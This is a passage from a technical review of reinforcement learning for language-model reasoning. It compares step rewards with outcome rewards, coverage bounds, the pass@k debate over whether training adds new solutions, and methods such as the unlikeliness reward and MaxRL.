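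Both calculations also assume that the chance of a good step stays reasonably high throughout the solution. They assume that the scores are correct and that the update credits each score to the step that received it. Summing the scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, does not reliably do this. Improving one step must also not make another worse, although all steps share the same parameters. Finally, the constant factor *e* is optimistic, because a rare step seldom appears in the samples and an ordinary policy gradient therefore raises its odds more slowly.

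### Coverage of whole traces and of single steps

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a formal version of the comparison between a million attempts and forty step samples. They ask how long it takes to sample from a target distribution $\pi^\star$, given a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the answer check returns only 1 or 0, the target is the base model's own distribution restricted to correct traces. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target exceeds the base model's probability for a whole trace $y$ on a problem $x$:

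$$C_{\text{seq}}(x) = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With such a check, this factor is the same for every correct trace and equals one divided by the base model's success rate. In the twenty-step task, it is about a million. Despite the name, a large value is unfavourable because it means that the base model rarely produces the target output.

Step-level coverage is the same factor for a single step $y_h$, given the steps before it:

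$$C_{\text{step}}(x) = \max_{h,\, y_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^\star(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

For a single step, the factor is the base model's value after the step divided by its value before the step, whereas the advantage is the difference between these values. In the twenty-step task, every correct step doubles the chance of success, so step-level coverage is 2.

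The factors multiply along a trace, so step-level coverage never exceeds sequence-level coverage, but with $H$ steps sequence-level coverage can be as large as $C_{\text{step}}^H$. Rohatgi and colleagues connect each measure to a sampling method. Drawing whole traces until one passes takes time proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. Drawing one step at a time, and keeping each with a probability proportional to the value of the resulting partial solution, takes about $C_{\text{step}} \times H$ time, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the twenty-step task, this is 2 × 20 = 40.

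They also give a lower bound for methods that can only check outcomes. These methods may face an intractable search because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. In the twenty-step task, if only one of 2²⁰ equally likely responses is correct, each failed attempt rules out only that response, so even a method that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average. The check can't guide the search because it returns 0 whether a response has one wrong step or twenty.

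The exponential saving depends on accurate values, and Rohatgi and colleagues stress that computing them exactly is usually intractable too. As on other hard tasks, rollouts from the base model would almost always give the early steps a score of zero, because only one in 524,288 would finish the solution after a correct first step. The scores must therefore come from another source, such as a judge.

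### What carries over to training

These results concern sampling at inference, where an algorithm steers the output of an unchanged base model. Like sampling, training has to find good solutions, but it must also change the parameters so that the model writes such solutions without help, including on new problems.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of the result for training, in a simplified setting. Their model has fixed internal features and trains only a final linear layer. Every problem has exactly one correct response, made up of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. If the base model already gives that response a probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks that training needs grows as $1/\alpha$. For problems on which the base model is no better than chance, the worst-case totals with each kind of reward are

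$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{k^N + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\right) \text{ for outcomes}, \qquad \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{Nk + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\right) \text{ for tokens}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate, and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. With two choices at each of twenty positions, $k^N$ is about a million and $Nk$ is 40, as in the search. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no other learner could do substantially better from outcome checks alone.

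The method behind the token result differs considerably from ordinary reinforcement learning. The model first generates a response in the normal way. If that fails, the algorithm builds a correct response one token at a time, trying candidates until the checker accepts one, and then trains the model on the result. Half the candidates come from the base model and half are uniformly random, so every token has a probability of at least $1/(2k)$ of being proposed, where $k$ is the vocabulary size. This minimum is useful when the vocabulary is small, but it is only one in 300,000 for the Qwen model that Rohatgi and colleagues used, which has a vocabulary of about 150,000. If a step is a whole line of mathematics, random sampling will practically never produce a correct one.

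Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a simulation in which the model learned from its own samples. On problems where the base model's chance of giving the correct response was close to zero, training with process rewards raised that chance on average, while training with outcome rewards left it at zero.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that step rewards can reshape a model's output round by round until it explores behaviour that was once improbable. In a small experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The expression factorises into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

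The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer. For the step reward, a language model judge gave partial credit for five components of the known solution, and the credit grew exponentially from step to step. The team also fine-tuned two other starting policies, one towards the correct answer and one away from it.

| Starting policy | Before reinforcement learning | After outcome reward | After step reward |
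|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

From the very large difference in the top row, Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. But a solution that appears in 4% of samples is not rare, since 128 attempts would include at least one about 99% of the time. The top row is therefore better evidence that the step reward speeds up learning than that it helps the model reach new solutions. In the bottom row, the starting policy never reached the answer, and training with the step reward did not change that, although the average reward rose to about 0.6. The judge also had the solution to this one problem built into it, and the team describes the set-up as idealised.

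Another experiment in the same paper makes the weak result for the outcome reward harder to interpret. Training on an outcome reward alone raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B produced a particular film quote from 3.52% to 99.9%, so a starting rate near 4% does not necessarily prevent learning. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached 10.0% with the outcome reward and nearly 50% with a reward for closeness to the target text. This second reward was dense, but it scored the whole output rather than its steps. A starting rate of 0.48% also still means about one success in 200 attempts.

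The training objective can also limit how common a rare solution becomes. Clay and colleagues write the objective as the reward divided by a constant $c$, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With an outcome reward of 1, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of a correct trace by $e^{1/c}$, however long training continues. If $c$ is 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million solution cannot rise above about 2%. A run meant to make very rare solutions common would need a weaker penalty, a larger total reward or a reference policy that moves along with training.

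### A rare combination or a rare step

A success rate of one in a million can arise in very different ways. The table compares three invented problems that look almost identical when we count only complete successes.

| Problem | Base model's success rate | Step-level coverage | Step samples with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 1/2 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2 | 40 |
| Ten steps at 1/2 and one at 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,024,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
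| Nineteen certain steps and one at 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,019 |

The argument for step rewards works well for the problem with twenty steps that each have an even chance of being right, because its solution is a rare combination of common steps. It fails for the problem with a single one-in-a-million step. The checker would mark that step correct, but the model has to write it first, which takes as many tries as finding a complete solution without a checker. All three problems have nearly the same pass@k at every k, so a failure on that measure does not show whether step rewards could help.

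The odds calculation applies only when the step appears in the samples, because the update acts only on sampled steps. Multiplying the odds by *e* fourteen times would turn one in a million into slightly better than even, but a step that rare would appear in about one group in 15,600, even if all 64 traces reached the point where it was needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem for process rewards includes the same limit, since the resources required depend on the least likely token of the correct response.

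Whether a step is rare also depends on where the scorer divides the text. A line of twenty tokens, each with probability one half, has about a one-in-a-million chance of being produced, even though each token is common. Scoring every token would make the line a rare combination of common steps instead of a single rare step, provided that the scorer could judge unfinished lines accurately. Rohatgi and colleagues observe that finished segments are often easier to judge than unfinished ones. Shorter steps therefore improve coverage but make accurate scores harder to obtain.

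### Errors in the scores

Both forty-sample calculations assumed a perfect checker. If the checker instead passes every good step but also one bad step in ten, each accepted step in the twenty-step task is right with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, and all twenty are right only 15% of the time. A final answer check can catch the failures, so a success takes about seven tries on average. With 100 steps, it would take almost 14,000. The number of tries again grows exponentially with length, but much more slowly than without a checker.

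Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can compound even when the sampler never takes a wrong step. In one of their examples, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The estimated value of a partial string is exact unless the last letter is a, in which case it is too high by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$. The step-by-step sampler never writes a c, but it writes too many a's. For strings of length $H$, its distance from the target distribution grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until the two distributions barely overlap. With a 10% error, strings of 10,000 letters contain about 5,238 a's on average, compared with 5,000 under the target distribution, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 100.

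This error reduces variety but not correctness, so it would not stop a model from finding a solution. It matters more in repeated training, where every round could favour the same letter. If each update multiplied a letter's probability by its score, a 10% bias towards *a* would make it about 117 times as likely as *b* after fifty updates. A systematic bias like this accumulates, whereas random errors can average out over many samples.

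Scores that arrive late cause a more direct failure. In another task from the same paper, the last bit of each block shows whether the block is correct, but the model makes the decisive choice one position earlier. A trained scorer learned to read that last bit long before it learned to predict it. A sampler that only moves forward must therefore guess at each decisive choice, and with ten blocks it would guess them all correctly about once in a thousand tries.

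Rohatgi and colleagues propose backtracking as a remedy. Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk through the tree of partial solutions. At each point it can add a step, with a probability that depends on the base model and the estimated value, or delete the latest step, with a probability that grows with the estimated value of the current partial solution. The walk therefore enters an overrated partial solution more often but also backs out of it more often. These two effects balance exactly, so if the final answer check is accurate, errors in the estimated values of partial solutions affect how long the walk takes but not which complete solutions it reaches most often in the long run. When every estimated value is within a constant factor of the true one, the total time grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps instead of exponentially. The guarantee does not cover a scorer that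 gives zero to a good step, since zero is not within any constant factor of a positive value.

One test of VGB used a small language model that had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed properly. On an unfamiliar opening, the model alone was right 2.8% of the time. Step-by-step sampling with a trained scorer raised this to 58.0%. VGB, which adds backtracking, raised it to 93.2% but took about 393 moves per completion instead of 17. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight candidate tokens at each position was slightly more accurate, at 97.5%, but produced only 18 distinct correct completions in 3,000 samples, compared with 137 for VGB.

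This kind of backtracking happens while an algorithm generates text, and the usual training update has no equivalent. If faulty scores make a bad behaviour common, the next round of training starts from a model that already behaves that way, and only better scores or the final answer check can reverse it.

### What outcome rewards can still do

The argument for step rewards seems to conflict with the theorem of Jia and colleagues that, given good coverage, learning from totals is statistically not much harder than learning from step rewards. Their method is simple. Each recorded trace comes with its total reward $R$, and the learner fits a step reward $\hat{r}$ so that its sum along every trace comes as close as possible to $R$. It can then use the fitted step rewards as if someone had supplied them. For a new policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated total reward is at most of the order of

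$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of traces, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which the new policy visits some state and action more often than the policy that produced the data.

The proof shows that errors in a fitted reward cannot cancel in every recorded total. This is surprising, because a reward that is too high on one step and too low on another could seem to match the totals until a new policy combined the steps differently. But many traces pass through the same state, and given that state, the steps before it vary independently of the steps after it. An error in the earlier steps therefore cannot always be offset by an equal and opposite error in the later ones, and the mismatch would show up in the totals.

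Written solutions lack this feature when the state is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces. In the twenty-step task, a policy that always succeeds reaches the correct final text about a million times as often as the base model does, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is about a million. The theorem holds, but its bound contains the same large number that step rewards are supposed to avoid.

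We could describe the task more compactly, so that the state records only how many steps the model has taken. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, but the reward no longer fits the theorem, which requires the total reward to be a sum over steps. Success in this task is a product over steps, because a single wrong step makes it zero. For all-or-nothing rewards like this, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that a learner with only outcome labels may need a number of traces that grows as $2^H$, even when the data cover every state and action well. Both descriptions of the twenty-step task therefore give a figure of about a million traces.

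Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu draw a different contrast with Jia and colleagues by separating the statistical problem of fitting a reward function from the computational problem of finding a response that scores well. A learner may be able to infer a good reward function from a modest number of traces and still have to query it exponentially often to find such a response.

The theorem about totals applies to a fixed set of recorded traces, where even perfect step labels would give limited help with a long solution. Among a thousand random attempts at the twenty-step task, the best would typically get about the first ten steps right. Labels could identify those steps but not supply the rest. The gain in the original argument comes from combining step scores with new samples that start further along in the solution.

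Training with outcome rewards can also build on gradual progress if easier problems are available. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) analyses training with an outcome verifier and gives an upper bound on the number of traces the method must sample, which is roughly the number of problems times their sequence-level coverage. That coverage is small for short problems. Suppose a set of two-step problems uses the same kinds of step as the earlier ten-step problem. At 30% per step, the model solves 9% of them, so a group of 64 attempts contains about six successes. If training on final answers raises each kind of step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time without having received any step scores.

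This route requires short problems that exercise the right steps, and the skills learned from them must carry over to longer solutions. The worst-case lower bounds do not rule it out, because real problems often share steps. An experiment that compares step rewards with outcome rewards only on hard problems may therefore overstate the need for step scores.

### Whether training only selects existing thoughts

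The discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper raised an objection more fundamental than the amount of sampling required. A neural network gives some probability to every possible string, but that does not mean the algorithm it has learned could produce every string. For example, a network trained as a calculator gives a tiny probability to answering "duck" when asked for two plus two, but that answer would be noise rather than unlikely arithmetic. Similarly, a language model gives some probability to the text of a proof far beyond its understanding. On this view, pretraining creates the algorithm, and reinforcement learning only selects among the thoughts it can already produce.

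One counterargument is that pass@k measurements do not settle whether training can reach behaviours the base model rarely produces, since the base model may do better over many attempts simply because its output is more varied. Each update also makes rewarded reasoning more likely, and the next update uses samples from the changed model. Over many rounds, solutions that the base model rarely produced could become common.

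The two sides are partly discussing different cases. In the twenty-step task, the base model writes each required step half the time, so training can produce the solution by selecting among steps the model already writes. The objection is stronger when a solution needs a step that the model practically never writes. The commenter who raised it granted that better single steps could bring exponential gains on long tasks, but argued that a ceiling would remain. The reply would work in that case only if training on other steps also made the missing step more likely, an effect that the odds calculation does not include.

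The calculation also assumes that the base model continues correct partial solutions as well late in a solution as at the start, even though its own attempts almost never get that far. The bracket experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The model that Rohatgi and colleagues trained was nearly perfect at completing familiar openings but far worse on unfamiliar ones. If a reasoning model behaves similarly, a correct nineteenth step may be much less likely than a correct first step, and more of the twenty steps would be rare than the calculation assumes.

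## The pass@k dispute over training on final answers

The argument for step rewards assumes that training on final answers falls short in some way. The usual claim is that such training makes solutions the model already produces more frequent without adding new ones. Much of the evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

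For mathematics, the team compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. For code and visual reasoning, the starting models were not base models. The team gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

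With one sample per problem, the models trained on final answers solved more problems than their base models. As k, the number of samples, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained ones on code and visual reasoning.

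To find out whether the algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six methods on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The table gives some of their scores, in percent.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
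| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, in which base models consistently do better at large k. Single-attempt accuracy more than doubled in every run, while pass@256 barely changed in most runs, and PPO and Reinforce++ ended slightly above the base model. The one clear drop came when GRPO training continued to 450 steps, by which time the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training adds little at large k than that it inevitably lowers performance there.

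This dispute concerns outcome rewards. Yue and colleagues define the reward as 1 for an exactly correct final answer, or for code that passes its unit tests, and they describe no run that scored individual steps. PPO's second network doesn't count as step scoring, because it predicts the final reward. Their result therefore doesn't show what a PRM would have done. Setlur and colleagues separately measured pass@N under step rewards.

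### Whether the base model already had the solutions

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the starting policy solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting policy had missed.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text of $T$ tokens is to a model:

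$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{p_t}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$ given the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity near 1 means that the model gave almost every token a high probability. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from each model. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, about the same as the base model's most typical solutions. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already lay within the base model's distribution.

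The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Perplexity averages over tokens, so one very unlikely step may barely change it. Adding one token with a probability of one in a million to a 1,000-token solution raises its perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never produce a solution that depends on that token. The test shows that the trained model's solutions have low perplexity under the base model, but not that the base model would have found them. It also covered only two problems.

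*Lucky guesses* are a more awkward problem for the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. To limit lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. They then read every solution with a correct answer to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time.

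| Problems with at least one sound solution | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

They left out one further AIME problem for the base model because its solution skipped steps and they couldn't judge it. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that many of the base model's rare successes came from correct reasoning. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, and find that RLVR does better on that measure.

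Formal proofs avoid the guessing problem because the proof assistant Lean accepts only a complete, valid proof. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) applied GRPO to a prover already trained on written proofs and tested it on 200 held-out theorems. Pass@1 to pass@16 rose substantially, but with several hundred attempts per theorem, the trained model solved fewer than the model it started from. This is the clearest evidence that lucky guesses don't explain why the pass@k curves cross.

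Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than the base model at every k, so pass@k can detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve. But the distilled model had learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning runs had only the model's own attempts and a check on the answer. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internal representations and concludes that RLVR changes the output distribution without reshaping how the network represents arithmetic reasoning errors.

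### What failing k times can show

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is $p$, the chance of $k$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that remains compatible with the failures at the usual 95% level:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

| Failed attempts | Highest compatible success rate | Roughly one in |
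|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 342 |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 2,735 |
| 16,384 | 0.018% | 5,470 |

A problem described as "unsolvable at pass@256" can be one that the model solves once in a hundred tries. Even 16,384 failures don't rule out a success rate near one in a million, like that of the twenty-step task.

Chance can also make a problem look newly solved or newly lost. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in 256, and we test the model twice without changing it, using 256 samples each time, the problem will look newly solved 23% of the time and newly lost another 23%. A list of newly solved problems therefore needs a list of newly lost ones beside it, because chance alone would produce about as many of each.

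A higher score at large k also doesn't make a model more capable in any ordinary sense. A model that always solves 80% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest scores 80% at every k. One that solves every problem 5% of the time scores 5% with one attempt and practically 100% with 256. If each problem had twenty plausible answers, the second model could get those scores by guessing among them.

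Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's less varied output explains their result. They raised the model's temperature until its output was as varied, token by token, as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher, so the loss of variety explains only part of the result.

### ProRL and the count of gained and lost problems

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, claims that long enough training does expand what a model can solve. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* attributes shrinking coverage to overly specialised pretraining and too little reinforcement learning.

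ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it compares the trained model with that starting model rather than with a base model. It uses GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. Training penalises the model for departing from a reference policy, and one of the changes periodically resets that reference. A fixed reference limits how common a rare solution can become, and each reset moves that limit.

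Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested the ProRL models with far more samples. They drew up to 8,192 samples per math problem and up to 16,384 per problem on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that includes tasks the ProRL team had identified as hard for the starting model. They grouped the problems by which model had solved them at least once, and did the same for other models trained on checked answers.

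| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL's starting policy failed 841 problems at every attempt. The trained model solved 48 of them, but it failed more than three times as many that the starting policy had solved. Chance would tend to balance gains and losses, so it can't account for that gap, although some individual gains and losses are probably noise.

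The mathematics figures deserve some caution. On the 2024 AIME, the starting policy solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Random guessing would solve nearly every problem in that many attempts. But most of ProRL's losses were in other subjects, where it lost 113 problems and gained 39.

Its gains came on certain kinds of task, such as colouring graphs, transforming rows of symbols and answering questions about dice. Wu, Xuan and colleagues offer two explanations. Some of these tasks combine small operations that the starting policy could already do separately, and training made the full combination likely enough to appear. On others, the starting policy had some of the ability needed but didn't give its answer in the required format. The first explanation fits the argument that training can make a rare combination of common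 steps frequent. Learning the required format makes the model more useful, but it is hardly a new form of reasoning.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the first explanation more generally, arguing that sharpening a model's existing abilities lets it find solutions it previously could not. On this view, a model can learn to solve new problems even if training only sharpens abilities it already has.

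Wu, Xuan and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by imitating written solutions and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In total across their six mathematics benchmarks at k = 256, imitation gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. As with distillation, the model trained by imitation had the advantage of learning from solutions it had not written.

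### Why rare correct solutions fade

Training can lose solutions even though the reward treats all correct answers alike, because the update does not affect them all equally. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a policy gradient acts on a response in proportion to the model's current probability of writing it, since that probability determines how often the response is sampled.

To see the consequence, suppose a model chooses among a common correct solution, a rare correct solution and a wrong one. It has one adjustable score for each, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. If training follows the exact policy gradient in small steps, the probabilities change as follows.

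| Total accuracy | Common correct solution | Rare correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5% | 20.0% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 49.4% | 0.64% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 0.39% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.13% |

At the start, the update raises the common correct solution's score 40 times as much as the rare one's. Both become more frequent for a while because the wrong solution becomes less frequent. Later the common solution grows so fast that it takes probability from the rare one too. An update that multiplied every solution's probability by the exponential of its reward would keep the ratio between the two correct solutions at 40 to 1, and the rare one would end at about 2.4%. The rare solution therefore loses probability because of the update rule, not the reward itself.

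Sampling error makes matters worse in real training. If a correct solution appears once in 200 attempts on average, 96% of groups of eight attempts will not include it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) models this case and finds that training can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct attempt appears. It predicts losses mainly on problems the base model solves only occasionally.

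He and colleagues found that GRPO seldom reinforces rare correct solutions, even when they are sampled. For 800 training theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by probability under the starting policy, then checked which correct ones had become more likely after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most common correct proofs but almost never that of the rarest. They suspect the optimiser causes this bias, because GRPO's formula does not itself favour likely proofs.

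This does not yet explain a fall in pass@k. In the three-solution example, the model loses a correct solution but solves the problem more often. Coverage shrinks only if the model also becomes less likely to use the lost approach on other problems, where that approach was the one that worked.

Nguyen and colleagues call this carry-over *negative interference*. If training updates the model on solution $y$ to problem $x$, then for a small learning rate $\eta$ the effect on solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ is approximately

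$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The last part is a dot product, which is negative when the two solutions pull the parameters in opposing directions. Reinforcing $y$ then makes $y'$ less likely, even if both are correct. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 problems and tracked correct solutions that the base model had written earlier. Those solutions became steadily less likely. Checkpoints with stronger interference also showed larger falls in pass@k, though this is a correlation.

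Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so it gradually replaced code during training. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, where the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%, although its pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4%.

### New problems hidden behind lost ones

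A later retest found that coverage can fall during a training run while pass@1 barely improves. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage, measured by pass@256, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

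They also followed the problems on which the base model had failed all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but more of the others stopped being solvable, so the total does not show those gains. The number of newly solvable problems is weak evidence on its own, because a second set of 256 samples from the base model would also solve some of the problems the first set missed.

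Their other experiment is more persuasive. They restricted updates to problems on which all eight sampled attempts had failed, and pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. Restricting updates to problems with more successes led to declines that grew with the number of successes. GRPO would get no training signal from a group of eight failures, but their version gives every wrong attempt a reward of −1, so the update makes those attempts less likely.

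This weakens Yue and colleagues' inference that falling totals mean no new abilities, but it doesn't overturn their measurements, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues reproduce. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a marked decline at large k for GRPO on the newer Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The largest models in any of these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues say their explanation still needs testing at larger scales.

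### Remedies that keep the outcome reward

If the update rule causes much of the damage, changing it might help even without step scores. He et al. work out which proofs a change would have to make more likely. Suppose training makes a correct proof 1.2 times as likely. If the model already finds a proof in half its attempts, pass@512 is almost 100% and can barely improve. If it finds one in every 512 attempts on average, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Gains in pass@$N$ therefore come mainly from proofs with a probability near $1/N$.

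Their *unlikeliness reward* pays more for rare correct proofs. It ranks the $G$ attempts in a group from most likely (rank 0) to least likely, and gives a correct attempt

$$r_i = 1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \text{rank}(y_i)}{G},$$

with $\beta = 0.25$, while wrong attempts still get 0. Take a group of 32 with two correct proofs, one the likeliest attempt and the other the least likely. Ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of about 3.9. With the new reward, the common proof gets 3.3 and the rare one 4.4.

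The change improved results at large numbers of attempts but slightly worsened them at one or two. He and his colleagues also counted how many of 9,600 training theorems each method solved during one pass through the set, with 32 attempts per theorem. The unchanged starting policy solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the best version with the unlikeliness reward 8,065. That version also used a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy and took two optimisation passes over each batch. The second optimisation pass helps by itself because GRPO stops reinforcing a proof once its probability has risen by a set fraction, so later updates reinforce the rarer proofs.

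*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shifts attention between problems instead of between solutions to one problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate $p$. The paper proposes maximising the average of $\log p$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

The factor $1/p$ gives hard problems more weight, and the sum shows that the objective includes pass@k at every k, while ordinary training includes only pass@1. In practice, the method, called MaxRL, divides by the group's average reward, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. This difference has a large effect on a correct attempt in a group of 16.

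| Correct attempts in the group | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 15 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

On the two Qwen3 models and four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL beat both the base model and GRPO on pass@k in seven of eight comparisons, and it matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. This is direct evidence that training with outcome rewards can raise pass@k above the base model's. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) has a similar aim and rewards the best result in a set of attempts instead of the average.

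Other methods select or weight the training problems. Nguyen and colleagues skip a problem if the model's single most likely answer is already right, and they add a penalty for forgetting the base model's solutions. This raised Minerva pass@256 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 71.7%, above the base model's 66.9%, though a smaller Qwen model's score stayed below its base model's. Chen, Zheng and colleagues weight problems by how much another update could add to pass@k. Their method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but on OlympiadBench its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

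Most of these remedies still need at least one successful attempt. The unlikeliness reward can favour a rare proof only after the model has written it, and MaxRL makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. For their maze experiment, the MaxRL team first trained the model briefly on example solutions so that its initial success rate would not be zero. Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoid this requirement by penalising failed attempts, but this doesn't show the model which failed attempt came closest to succeeding.

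## Process advantage verifiers, which reward progress

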